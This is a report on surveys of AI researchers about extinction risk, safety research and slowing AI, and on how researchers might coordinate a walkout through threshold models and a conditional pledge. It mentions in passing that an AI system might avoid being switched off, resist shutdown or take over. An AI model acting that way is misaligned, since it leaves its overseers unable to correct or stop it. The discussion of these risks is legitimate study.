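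The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives a 2023 mean of 16.2 percent for the general question. For a third version, limited to the next hundred years, *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4 percent, with answers ranging from effectively zero to near certainty. Both are well above the mean of 9 percent for "extremely bad" outcomes in the question with five options, so the wording affects the answers.

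Many of these respondents are optimists. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those optimists, about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. They have an obvious reason to support precautions that cause little delay. A long moratorium would be harder for them to accept, because it would postpone the benefits they expect.

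### Which harms worry them

Most respondents were more concerned about other risks than about extinction. In 2023 AI Impacts described eleven situations that might arise within thirty years and asked 1,345 people how much concern each deserved. The top concern was AI making it easy to spread false information, which 86 percent said deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The share was 79 percent for the manipulation of public opinion, 73 percent each for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses and for authoritarian rulers using it to control their populations, and 71 percent for worsening economic inequality.

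A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system with the wrong goals ranked seventh of the eleven by how extreme the concern was, just below bias in decisions such as hiring. People who gave more weight to harms they had already seen would produce roughly this order. As Grace and colleagues point out, respondents could have chosen a high level of concern because they thought a harm was likely, because they thought it would be disastrous, or both. The ranking therefore doesn't show whether researchers consider deepfakes worse than extinction, and a later survey in which only 3 percent named existential risk first has a similar limitation.

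The harms at the top of the list also call for different remedies. Slower development of frontier models might give society more time to prepare for false information, but existing models can already produce plenty of it, so someone worried mainly about that could reasonably prefer labels on AI-made pictures or rules for social media companies. Worry about engineered viruses is a better reason to delay a new model, since a more capable model could help an attacker do something that earlier ones couldn't.

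Respondents also took the possibility of runaway progress fairly seriously. AI Impacts asked them about an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave this argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. When asked specifically about a dramatic acceleration within two years of high-level machine intelligence, the median respondent gave it only a 20 percent chance. That is still high enough to justify some preparation, and it suggests that researchers in the wider field shared some of the concern about automated AI research expressed in the 2025 interviews.

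### Whom they trust to manage AI

Researchers who want to restrain the field need someone to set the terms and check that others follow them. The main evidence on whom researchers would trust to do this is a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML. About 20 percent of those invited took part (524 of 2,652).

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang et al., 2021) reports that respondents highly trusted international and scientific organisations to develop and use AI in the public interest. They moderately trusted most Western technology companies and had little trust in national militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. A strong majority also wanted machine-learning institutions to review work for possible harms before publication. These answers suggest that respondents would find a scientific body a more acceptable host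 for an agreement than a defence ministry. However, they were judging the companies as they were in 2019, before ChatGPT was released and competition between the labs became so intense.

Most respondents strongly objected to researchers building lethal autonomous weapons, but they objected much less to other military uses such as logistics. Willingness to refuse work probably also depends on the project, so a pledge against one narrow, clearly dangerous type of research should attract more people than a pledge against all work on AI capabilities.

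Grace and colleagues note that in the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, the median respondent gave an extremely bad outcome a 2 percent chance. That is lower than in any of the AI Impacts surveys, but Zhang and colleagues had reworded many of the questions, so the difference doesn't show that concern dipped and then recovered.

### More safety research, but not slower progress

The clearest change in what researchers want is greater support for prioritising safety research. AI Impacts defined this as work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI systems rather than improving their abilities, and asked how much society should prioritise it compared with the present. The share answering "more" or "much more" rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Only 167 people answered in 2016, so chance could have moved that year's figure by seven or eight points in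 either direction, but not by the 19 points between it and the 2022 figure. The rise from 2022 to 2023 is too small to mean much.

It is easy for researchers to agree, because more money for safety research means more grants and jobs in machine learning, and nobody has to give up a project. Still, the result shows that the field does not regard safety as a distraction invented by outsiders. Labs can also use it to gauge what their staff and applicants are likely to approve of.

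Respondents were less sure that the problem was urgent. AI Impacts showed some of them a description by Stuart Russell of how advanced AI could go wrong, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In 2023, 54 percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Someone who expects dangerous systems to be decades away can consistently hold these views, which give that person little reason to stop work now.

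Fifty-five percent of respondents also said that people's concerns about future risks from AI come "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can believe this and still think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction. But the belief might make them reluctant to join a public campaign if they expect to be alongside people whose arguments they consider ignorant.

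On speed itself, AI Impacts asked in 2023 how fast AI would have to advance worldwide in the following five years for respondents to feel "most optimistic for humanity's future". The answers were:

| Preferred rate of progress | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slower progress was preferred by 35 percent and faster progress by 39 percent, while the median respondent chose the current speed. Since neither group was a majority, a campaigner for slower progress and an AI company opposed to it could both truthfully say that most researchers did not share the other's preference. Only one in twenty chose "much slower", the option nearest to a halt.

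This result is more informative because respondents were told to assume that "any change in speed affects all projects equally", so they didn't have to worry about losing to a rival lab or to China. If most researchers had privately wanted to slow down and continued only because everyone else did, they could have said so here. In 2023, competitive pressure was therefore not holding back a majority that wanted restraint, at least among conference authors. A particular lab may still have had such a majority, and the question asked what would make respondents optimistic, which is slightly different from what they would support.

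In 2023, 70 percent of respondents wanted more priority for safety research, while 35 percent preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who preferred slower progress also wanted more safety research, they would make up only half of those who wanted more safety research. Support for safety research therefore can't be counted as support for a slowdown.

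## Why do surveys of researchers give such different pictures?

Large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median conference author put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 percent. But *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reported that only 3 percent of the researchers surveyed named existential risk as their greatest worry. Someone asking whether researchers would join a slowdown could reach opposite answers depending on which number they used.

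### Asking for one worry

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) found authors through arXiv, a free online archive where researchers post their papers. They collected 43,325 papers posted in four AI categories between January 2020 and February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of the authors in the summer of 2024, offering no payment. The sample included people who use AI tools in other sciences and social scientists who study AI, as well as people who develop machine-learning methods. The team analysed 4,260 responses from people in more than 90 countries, 77 percent of whom worked in universities or research organisations.

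Of these people, 3,718 wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the answers by hand into 51 categories. An answer could go into as many as three, so the shares add up to more than 100 percent. These are some of them:

| Greatest worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse (incorrect or inappropriate use) | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
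| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Speed of development | 1.6% |
| Progress slowing down | 1.0% |

The team also compared researchers with the British public, using a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, and found researchers much more positive. Nine percent of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, against 28 percent of the public. Fewer than 1 percent thought AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, against 36 percent. But the two groups picked the same top three from a list of harms: disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. The public put worse customer service fourth, while researchers chose people spending less time with one another. The comparison is rough because the researchers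 came from all over the world, though those based in Britain gave similar answers to the rest.

### How both results can hold for the same people

A researcher might think there is a 95 percent chance that AI will fill elections with false information and a 5 percent chance that it will cause human extinction. If AI Impacts asked her how likely extinction is, she would say 5 percent. If the UCL team asked what worries her most, she would say disinformation, because she is nearly certain it will happen. If 97 out of 100 researchers were like her and the other three worried most about extinction, a survey would find a median extinction estimate of 5 percent on the first question, and 3 percent of researchers would name extinction on the second.

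Something like this happened within the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose respondents gave the 5 percent median but were most concerned about false information.

If the imaginary researcher weighed each harm by its probability, 95 percent for false information and 5 percent for extinction, she would put extinction first as long as she thought it more than 19 times as bad, as almost anyone would. So either she means something else by "worry", such as what she expects to see in her lifetime, or she doesn't really rely on the 5 percent when she thinks about AI. The difference matters for restraint because people are unlikely to give up a salary over a probability they give only when asked.

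The format of the question also explains much of the difference. In 2023, 86 percent of AI Impacts respondents said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, yet fewer than 9 percent of UCL respondents named it when asked for a single worry. When people can give only one answer, many who care about a risk will name a different one. The same must be true of existential risk, so the 3 percent who named it can't be the share of researchers who take it seriously.

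A closed list can miss concerns that respondents would raise in answer to an open question. People tend to choose from the options they are given, and only 115 of the 1,345 AI Impacts respondents who rated the eleven scenarios added one of their own. The list did not include hype or privacy, each of which UCL respondents mentioned more often than existential risk.

The UCL ranking also depends on how finely the team divided the answers. Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that dividing them involved subjective judgement, and that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding together existential risk, alignment and control, and human disempowerment gives up to 8.4 percent, or less if some answers were in more than one category. That would put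 fear of losing control close to misinformation in the ranking. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of bad use, but Karanam found that few of them gave details. That quarter could include someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to make a virus, an outcome that might be as bad as anything in the existential category.

### What is a probability from a survey worth?

The UCL team mainly objects that asking experts for probabilities, as the AI Impacts surveys do, hides how uncertain the experts are and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. The second objection is a little unfair, since AI Impacts also asked about eleven scenarios, but several AI researchers have made similar objections.

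Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that respondents were analyzing the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would.

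Dietterich is right that the assumption makes the five-outcome question hard to interpret, because a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible still has to divide 100 percent among their effects. But the general question about extinction, which didn't require this assumption, also had a median of 5 percent, so the assumption alone can't explain the result.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He objected that it invited "baseless speculation" about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI could do, or when. He feared that such talk distracts from more urgent problems. Katja Grace replied that at least one survey should find out whether researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that different kinds of worries together give a reason for care. Even the version of the question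 about people's inability to control AI omits most of the details van Erven wanted.

His answers presumably remain in the data despite his regret, so at least one respondent answered questions he considered badly posed. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* argues that most machine-learning researchers have nothing in mind that corresponds to a probability of AI catastrophe, even if they will give one in a survey. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) makes a related complaint about individual estimates. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent, and Shendruk objects that the number made his warning sound scientific, though no data supported it.

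There is good evidence that wording can change survey estimates enormously. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and gave their answers as odds. Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Wording also affects AI researchers' answers. In 2023, researchers asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task said 17. Those asked for the probability by certain dates gave answers that implied 34 years.

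AI Impacts replies that someone who believes the risk is one in a million, and feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1, not 5. The many answers of 10 percent or more are also hard to explain as clumsy attempts at a tiny number. And if practice with small probabilities lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about the subject should give lower ones, but they gave similar or slightly higher ones. These are decent arguments, but all four versions of the extinction question used percentages, so the agreement between them can't show what researchers would have said if they had seen the lightning example first.

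Grace argues that even rough forecasts are enough to disprove the old claim that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are reliable, and she concedes that it isn't clear which "extremely bad outcomes" respondents had in mind, since some wrote about disasters other than extinction. So the 5 percent is decent evidence that many researchers don't dismiss catastrophe, but it is an unreliable estimate of the chance of extinction.

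### Who replies, and who is asking

The two groups also report different response rates for the UCL survey, 4 percent from AI Impacts and 7.6 percent from O'Donovan and colleagues. Both are correct, because the higher figure counts the 7,595 people who started the survey and the lower one counts only the 4,260 whose answers O'Donovan's team used. Calculated the same way as the lower figure, the response rate for AI Impacts' own 2023 survey was about 14 percent, more than three times as high.

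Most of the people AI Impacts contacted did not reply, and a fairly ordinary response bias could change the result. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance. If people with this view were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, only about 41 percent of all those contacted would hold it, and the median for the whole group would be below 5 percent.

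Dietterich was not the only critic who stayed away. When AI Impacts let people who declined the 2024 survey say why, two of the twelve who answered said they wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI. But the bias was probably not large, since respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median. Most people also had little chance to deliberately avoid the topic of extinction, because the invitation was vague and it first came up on the third page of questions.

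Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the AI Impacts survey because she doesn't usually respond when strangers ask her to do work. She suggested that surveys like this attract junior people who get less email. That may be true, but seniority made little difference to the answers about extremely bad outcomes. Her other objection, that AI Impacts did not invite authors from the main AI ethics conferences, is harder to dismiss because those authors might have answered differently.

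Scientific American also raised funding as a possible source of bias. The funders of AI Impacts include organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and often treats AI as an existential threat. Grace answered that much of the money raised specifically for the survey goes to respondents, to reduce bias, and that it would be strange to pay for that and then introduce bias to please a funder. In 2022 she tried different logos and affiliations in the invitations, including those of institutes known for worrying about AI. The changes made no systematic difference to the response rate, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment.

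The UCL team has commitments too. Its survey was part of a publicly funded British project on giving the public a voice in AI, and its paper urges policymakers to concentrate on risks that already concern the public rather than speculative ones. These commitments don't mean the team bent its results. It had expected researchers and the public to hold markedly different opinions, and was surprised by how much they agreed about harms. In both surveys, the organisers' interests probably had the most influence on which questions they asked and which answers they headlined. Reading the full tables of both is a reasonable protection against that.

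### The same question put to different people

Survey results differ partly because the respondents come from different groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares two polls that used the wording of the 2023 statement on extinction. Seventy percent of American voters agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, compared with about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 project in which several groups estimated the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38 percent among people with excellent forecasting records, 3 percent among AI experts and 4.75 percent among specialists in existential risk.

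The highest estimates come from people who already work on the problem. In February 2026, the organisers of an invitation-only meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed the attendees. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent. The lowest answer was 5 percent, the same as the median among conference authors. The two medians are not quite comparable, because the leaders were asked about every cause, not only AI. More importantly, people seldom become leaders in preventing a catastrophe unless they think it fairly likely. The 25 percent is useful for understanding what the safety community believes, but it doesn't show what machine-learning researchers in general would say if they studied the question more.

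Timing explains less of the conflict. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) pointed out that the UCL team surveyed researchers before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. But the 2023 AI Impacts survey was only eight months older. Both surveys are now out of date as measures of researchers' concern, but that doesn't explain why they differ.

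### Do unworried researchers know less about the danger?

People who work on AI safety often suspect that their colleagues are calm because they haven't heard the arguments. The most direct evidence on this is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), a survey of 111 people with research experience or graduate-level training in machine learning. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, and about one in ten respondents worked on AI safety.

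Many respondents knew little about the field's basic ideas. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. Fifteen percent of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors) agreed that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

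Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the relationship could also run the other way, since people who are already worried may read more about the risks. The safety researchers in the sample know the terms from their jobs, and many probably chose those jobs out of concern. Including them could produce a correlation even if reading had never changed anyone's mind. The correlation was also weak, with familiarity with instrumental convergence accounting for only about 5 percent of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated.

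Field's survey included a small experiment that helps test whether ignorance keeps people calm about AI risk. Each respondent read one of four randomly assigned passages: a piece by Stuart Russell on the difficulty of making AI do what people want, a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, an older warning about technology in general, or a news article that didn't mention existential risk. If ignorance were keeping people calm, the passages about AI risk should have raised their concern. The results shifted slightly in that direction, but too little to distinguish from chance. The test was weak, since reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so it could have detected only a large change in concern.

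The AI Impacts results are stronger evidence against the simple version of the ignorance theory. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject did not give much lower probabilities than everyone else, as they should have if researchers were calm because they had never considered it. Bengio's history fits a mixture of the two explanations, since reading about the danger changed his mind only after ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed him. If he is typical, sending researchers a reading list will do little to change their minds until something else has made the danger seem close.

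### Agreement about harms is not agreement about what to stop

A campaigner could get a large majority of researchers to sign a general enough statement. In Field's survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views don't quite contradict each other, but people who hold both would probably disagree with the other signers as soon as someone proposed a specific sacrifice.

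The UCL results suggest where researchers who worry about AI would disagree. Most respondents thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities, and most wanted advanced models to be open source, so that anyone could use and modify them. Researchers who fear the concentration of power in a few companies have good reason to want this, while those who fear malicious use have good reason to oppose it, because a company can't take back a model once people have copied it. A pledge to keep the most capable models closed would therefore appeal to the second group but put off the first.

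Many researchers also think the danger arises after their own work is finished. If the problem is criminals using AI, the obvious remedy is to stop the criminals, and the research can continue. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the survey, likewise found that researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream", which suggests they would welcome outside influence on the uses of AI more than on the research itself. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should answer for their effects, but researchers can accept that responsibility without agreeing to stop developing AI.

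Even fear of losing control of AI doesn't reliably go with a wish to delay it. UCL respondents who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent versus 1 percent). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The respondents who named those worries may not be the ones who wanted speed, but anyone seeking support for a slowdown among people who take advanced AI seriously will also find some of the keenest supporters of rapid development there.

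The 59 safety leaders also disagreed among themselves. When asked how the community's resources should change, 43 wanted more devoted to the danger of people using AI to seize power. Opinion leaned slightly towards devoting fewer resources to the danger of AI systems themselves taking over, mainly because of those who expected human-level AI later. They may have thought that AI takeover already had enough attention. Still, if people selected for their concern about catastrophe don't agree on which catastrophe needs more work, broad agreement among thousands of conference authors seems unlikely. A narrower proposal, such as delaying a model that helps its users design viruses and resists being shut down, could win support from both those who fear terrorists and those who fear runaway AI.

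## How could private worry become joint action?

Even if researchers agreed on one narrow demand, such as delaying a particular model, and most of them sincerely wanted it, they might all keep working as usual. Each would bear the full burden of acting but share the benefit with everyone else, and none may know how many colleagues feel the same way.

In 1965 the economist Mancur Olson described what is usually called the free-rider problem, in which people leave others to provide something that everybody will enjoy. Suppose 1,000 researchers would each give up $50,000 to have a dangerous model delayed, and a walkout would cost each of them $20,000 in lost pay. If they all walk out and win the delay, each is $30,000 better off by their own reckoning. But one person hardly affects whether the walkout succeeds. If she raises its chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, joining is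 worth $50 to her and costs her $20,000. And if the others win the delay without her, she benefits from it just as much as they do.

This arithmetic assumes that she counts only the benefit to herself. If she also counts the benefit to everyone else on Earth, reducing the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth far more than her salary. A researcher who takes that risk seriously therefore has less reason to free ride than a worker who wants a pay rise. But she would have to believe that her absence reduces the risk by even that much, and an engineer who expects a colleague to take over her project probably doesn't.

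Olson expected small groups to be better at joint action than large ones, because each member can see that their own contribution matters. That is true of twenty people who keep a large training run going, but not of thousands of conference authors.

### Why worried people may not know about each other

A researcher who would gladly do her part may still hold back because she thinks nobody else will. Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for people misstating what they want because they fear disapproval. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) notes that he used the idea to explain why the Iranian revolution and the Soviet collapse were so surprising. Opponents of a government keep quiet, each takes the others' silence for support, and the opposition looks tiny until something prompts many people to speak at once. Staff at an AI company risk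 much less than Soviet citizens did, but Jacob Coxon's complaint that senior people voice their fear only in private describes the same habit.

People can misjudge their peers even without any threat. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) summarises surveys of Princeton undergraduates about drinking on campus, published in 1993 by the psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller. Students rated themselves as less comfortable with the drinking than they believed the average student was, a pattern psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. One survey, of 94 students, asked about a ban on beer kegs. Students who thought their views on the ban differed from their peers' were less inclined to do anything about it. This is only a correlation, and complaining about a keg ban is easier for a student than giving up a job is for an AI researcher.

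Telling each person privately that others agree may not be enough to get them to act together. Suppose two engineers would each stop work if the other did, and a friend tells each of them separately that the other is willing. Neither knows that the other has been told, so each may still expect the other to stay at work. If the friend tells them together, that doubt disappears because their willingness has become common knowledge. The political scientist Michael Chwe has argued that this is why public events can move people when private messages with the same content cannot. An open letter works in a similar way, and John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the July 2026 staff statement creates common knowledge.

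### The threshold model

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled how people who watch one another before acting can end up acting together or not at all. Each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must act before the benefits of joining exceed the costs for that person. His main example was a riot, but he also applied the model to strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is dangerous. He expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds than teachers with it. By the same reasoning, a researcher whose visa depends on her job should have a higher threshold than a colleague who is a citizen.

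Imagine 100 people in a square, each with a different threshold, from 0 to 99, for how many others must be rioting before they join. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two people are now rioting, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 join.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters, so the riot ends with one. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching "a demented troublemaker", although the two crowds are almost identical.

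Let F(x) be the share of the group whose threshold is x or lower. If a share r of the group has acted, the share acting in the next period is F(r), and the process stops when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25 in a group of 100. Under this rule, if the standard deviation (a measure of how widely the thresholds are spread) is 12, the process stops at about four people. If it is 13, nearly all 100 join. The average threshold is the same in both groups, but the second has a few more people with very low thresholds.

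A survey average is therefore a poor basis for predicting a walkout. In an extreme case from Macy and Evtushenko, all 100 people have a threshold of 1, meaning each will act once one other person has. This group is far more willing to act than Granovetter's first crowd, but nothing happens because nobody will go first. Conversely, a less willing group can act if enough of its members have low thresholds. The very worried minority of conference authors, which grew between 2016 and 2022 while the median did not change, is the group most likely to have low thresholds.

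The domino effect also depends on people seeing one another act. Chwe studied groups in which people learn others' thresholds only through their own contacts. Close ties helped joint action more when thresholds were low, and looser ties helped more when thresholds were high. So a protest that needs five people might start in one close-knit team, while a protest that needs hundreds of people across several labs depends more on acquaintances who have changed employers or met at conferences.

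Real people are less predictable than the people in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko ran simulations in which people usually followed their thresholds but sometimes acted too early, failed to act, or dropped out. A little of this randomness restarted many of the stalled cascades, and it could start one in a group where no one would otherwise have gone first. By this account, one impulsive resignation at a quiet lab might set off a larger protest. But even at the lower of their two main noise levels, someone who wants a tenth of the group to go first has about a 12 percent chance of acting alone in each round. That seems too high for giving up a salary, though plausible for booing a speaker.

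### Do researchers know what their colleagues think?

If worry about AI is more common than researchers realise, telling them so could make it easier for them to act. The best-known test of that premise took place in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that gets computers to work with human language. Respondents said whether they agreed with a series of statements, then guessed what percentage of their peers would agree with each, choosing from five bands such as 20 to 40 percent.

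The team counted only people who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years. There were 327 of them, about 5 percent of everyone who qualified. These are some of the results as Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) later published them, with the average guess calculated from the middle of each band:

| Statement (shortened) | Average guess | Actually agreed |
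|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| The field should use more insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 57% | 73% |
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world | 71% | 87% |
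| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 35% | 41% |

Respondents misjudged their peers' views most on scaling, the strategy of making models larger and training them on more data. They thought nearly half of their peers believed it could solve almost everything, but only about one in six did. They also greatly underestimated their colleagues' interest in other disciplines. Michael and colleagues suggest that people who argue loudly online may give a false impression of the rest of the field.

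On average, NLP researchers in 2022 guessed almost exactly how many of their peers thought AI could cause a disaster on the scale of nuclear war. If anything, they were hiding optimism, since they underestimated how many colleagues expected the field to do good. This is fairly strong evidence against a large, secret majority of worried researchers in that field at that time.

The average guess can be close to the truth even when many individual guesses are far off. On regulation, the average was only six points too low, yet 31 percent of respondents thought that fewer than a fifth of their peers would agree. A researcher who guesses 10 percent when the truth is 41 may keep quiet, even if someone else's overestimate balances the average. Over the whole survey, respondents who called themselves completely confident were off by about 21 points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly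 confident, although the width of the bands accounts for some of that error.

The sample was skewed. Fifty-eight percent of respondents lived in the United States, compared with 35 percent of the members of the field's professional association, and Twitter was the most common way respondents had heard about the survey. Some guesses that look wrong could therefore be right about the whole field. But the skew can't easily explain the largest gaps. For example, people in industry were less keen on other disciplines than academics were, but even their 68 percent was well above the average guess.

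In 2024 AE Studio, a software company that also does AI safety research, surveyed about 125 researchers working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) on their own views and their guesses about their community's views. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that respondents accurately guessed which research directions their colleagues found promising. But they wrongly thought that most of the community expected artificial general intelligence within five years. They also expected their peers to regard safety research and work on AI capabilities as incompatible, when most did not.

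The second mistake was that these researchers thought their colleagues were stricter about advancing AI than they were. Correcting it might therefore make capabilities work seem more acceptable instead of encouraging restraint. Roughly two-thirds of the respondents did support pausing or slowing AI development, but they were volunteers who had seen a post on one of two forums, and many safety researchers may read neither. It is still uncertain where the alignment community stands. CaML ran *Community polls on alignment controversies II* partly because people it had spoken to disagreed about this.

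These surveys all measured what people believe. A walkout would depend on what people would do and what they expect their colleagues to do, and none of the surveys measured this in a representative sample of frontier lab staff.

### How a conditional pledge would work

A conditional pledge is meant for people who would act if enough others did. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, sets out a version for the staff of seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The author suspects that some researchers carry on with work that worries them because they feel powerless to change anything alone. The plan has five steps:

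1. A survey of lab employees finds out whether they would sign any version of the pledge, and what stops them if not. It would help to settle two numbers, N and K.
2. Employees sign on a secure website with their real names, and the website verifies where they work.
3. The website publishes the number of signers at each lab but disguises the labs as "Org. A", "Org. B" and so on. The names of signers stay secret.
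4. Once at least N people at every lab have signed, the pledge is triggered and the website publishes the names.
5. The signers then stop advancing AI capabilities for at least K months.

Suppose a lab has 100 researchers. Sixty would stop work if at least 50 others did, and the other 40 would never stop. Without a pledge, all 100 keep working because nobody is willing to go first, and an observer might conclude that they are content. If they were offered a pledge that took effect only at the 51st signature, each signer would be sure of having at least 50 others alongside, so all 60 could sign without risking a lone walkout.

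In Granovetter's terms, this group has two equilibria, one where nobody acts and one where 60 people do. If everyone waits to see others act first, nobody acts. A pledge lets the 60 act together, because people reveal their thresholds before anyone has to act.

The pledge does less to prevent free riding. Once 51 of the 60 willing people have signed, the other nine can leave the sacrifice to their colleagues. If too many of the 60 plan to do that from the start, the pledge never reaches 51 signatures. It also can't make people willing to stop. If only 40 of the 100 would ever agree to stop, the pledge fails, as it should.

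### Verifying signers without exposing them

The website has to verify that each signer works at a frontier lab without the lab finding out who has signed. The proposal offers ideas but no real solution, and says there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address. A leak before the trigger would be the worst outcome for signers, since it would expose them without the protection of numbers.

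Cryptographers have worked on a similar problem. Arun, Kate and colleagues (2018), in *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows*, designed a system for people who will accuse someone powerful only if others do too. Several independent organisations each hold a fragment of every accusation, and more than half of them would have to work together to learn who made it. Each accuser also sets a threshold for how many accusers, including themselves, must be revealed together. If three people file matching accusations with thresholds of 2, 3 and 5, the system reveals nothing. If a fourth person files one with a threshold of 3, the system reveals the accusations with thresholds of 2, 3 and 3 and keeps the one with a threshold of 5 hidden. Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want a threshold of 50, or even 500 or 5,000.

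Personal thresholds would suit lab staff better than one fixed N, because a citizen with savings and a visa holder with a family would need different numbers of colleagues to join them before acting. Project Callisto, a simpler escrow that thirteen American universities had adopted, has worked in practice. It holds reports of sexual assault until a second person names the same attacker. Arun and colleagues cite a finding that survivors who visited its website were five times as likely to report the crime as those who did not, though people who seek out such a site may already be more inclined to report.

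The escrow design still needs somebody to certify who each person is. Arun and colleagues suggest that an employer could register all its staff on arrival, so that registering wouldn't reveal anyone's intentions, but an AI company is unlikely to do this for a pledge to stop its own work. An independent body could check passports, but a passport doesn't show who employs its holder. A manager could also sign just to see what happens. The escrow discourages this because a false signer's name is revealed along with everyone else's. The pledge's public totals would make probing easier, because a manager who saw them rise after a tense meeting could guess who had signed. Publishing rounded totals once a month would reduce this risk, but the pledge would lose some momentum.

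### Dismissal, visas and cheap signatures

Secrecy protects signers only until the trigger, when the employer receives a complete list of their names. Obsolete's *AI worker power is near its peak* reports that Google fired 50 employees in 2024 after they protested against a contract with the Israeli government. A lab would find it harder to fire several hundred people who train its best model, but each signer has to worry that it might still fire a few as an example. The law might protect some signers, depending on the country and the form of the walkout.

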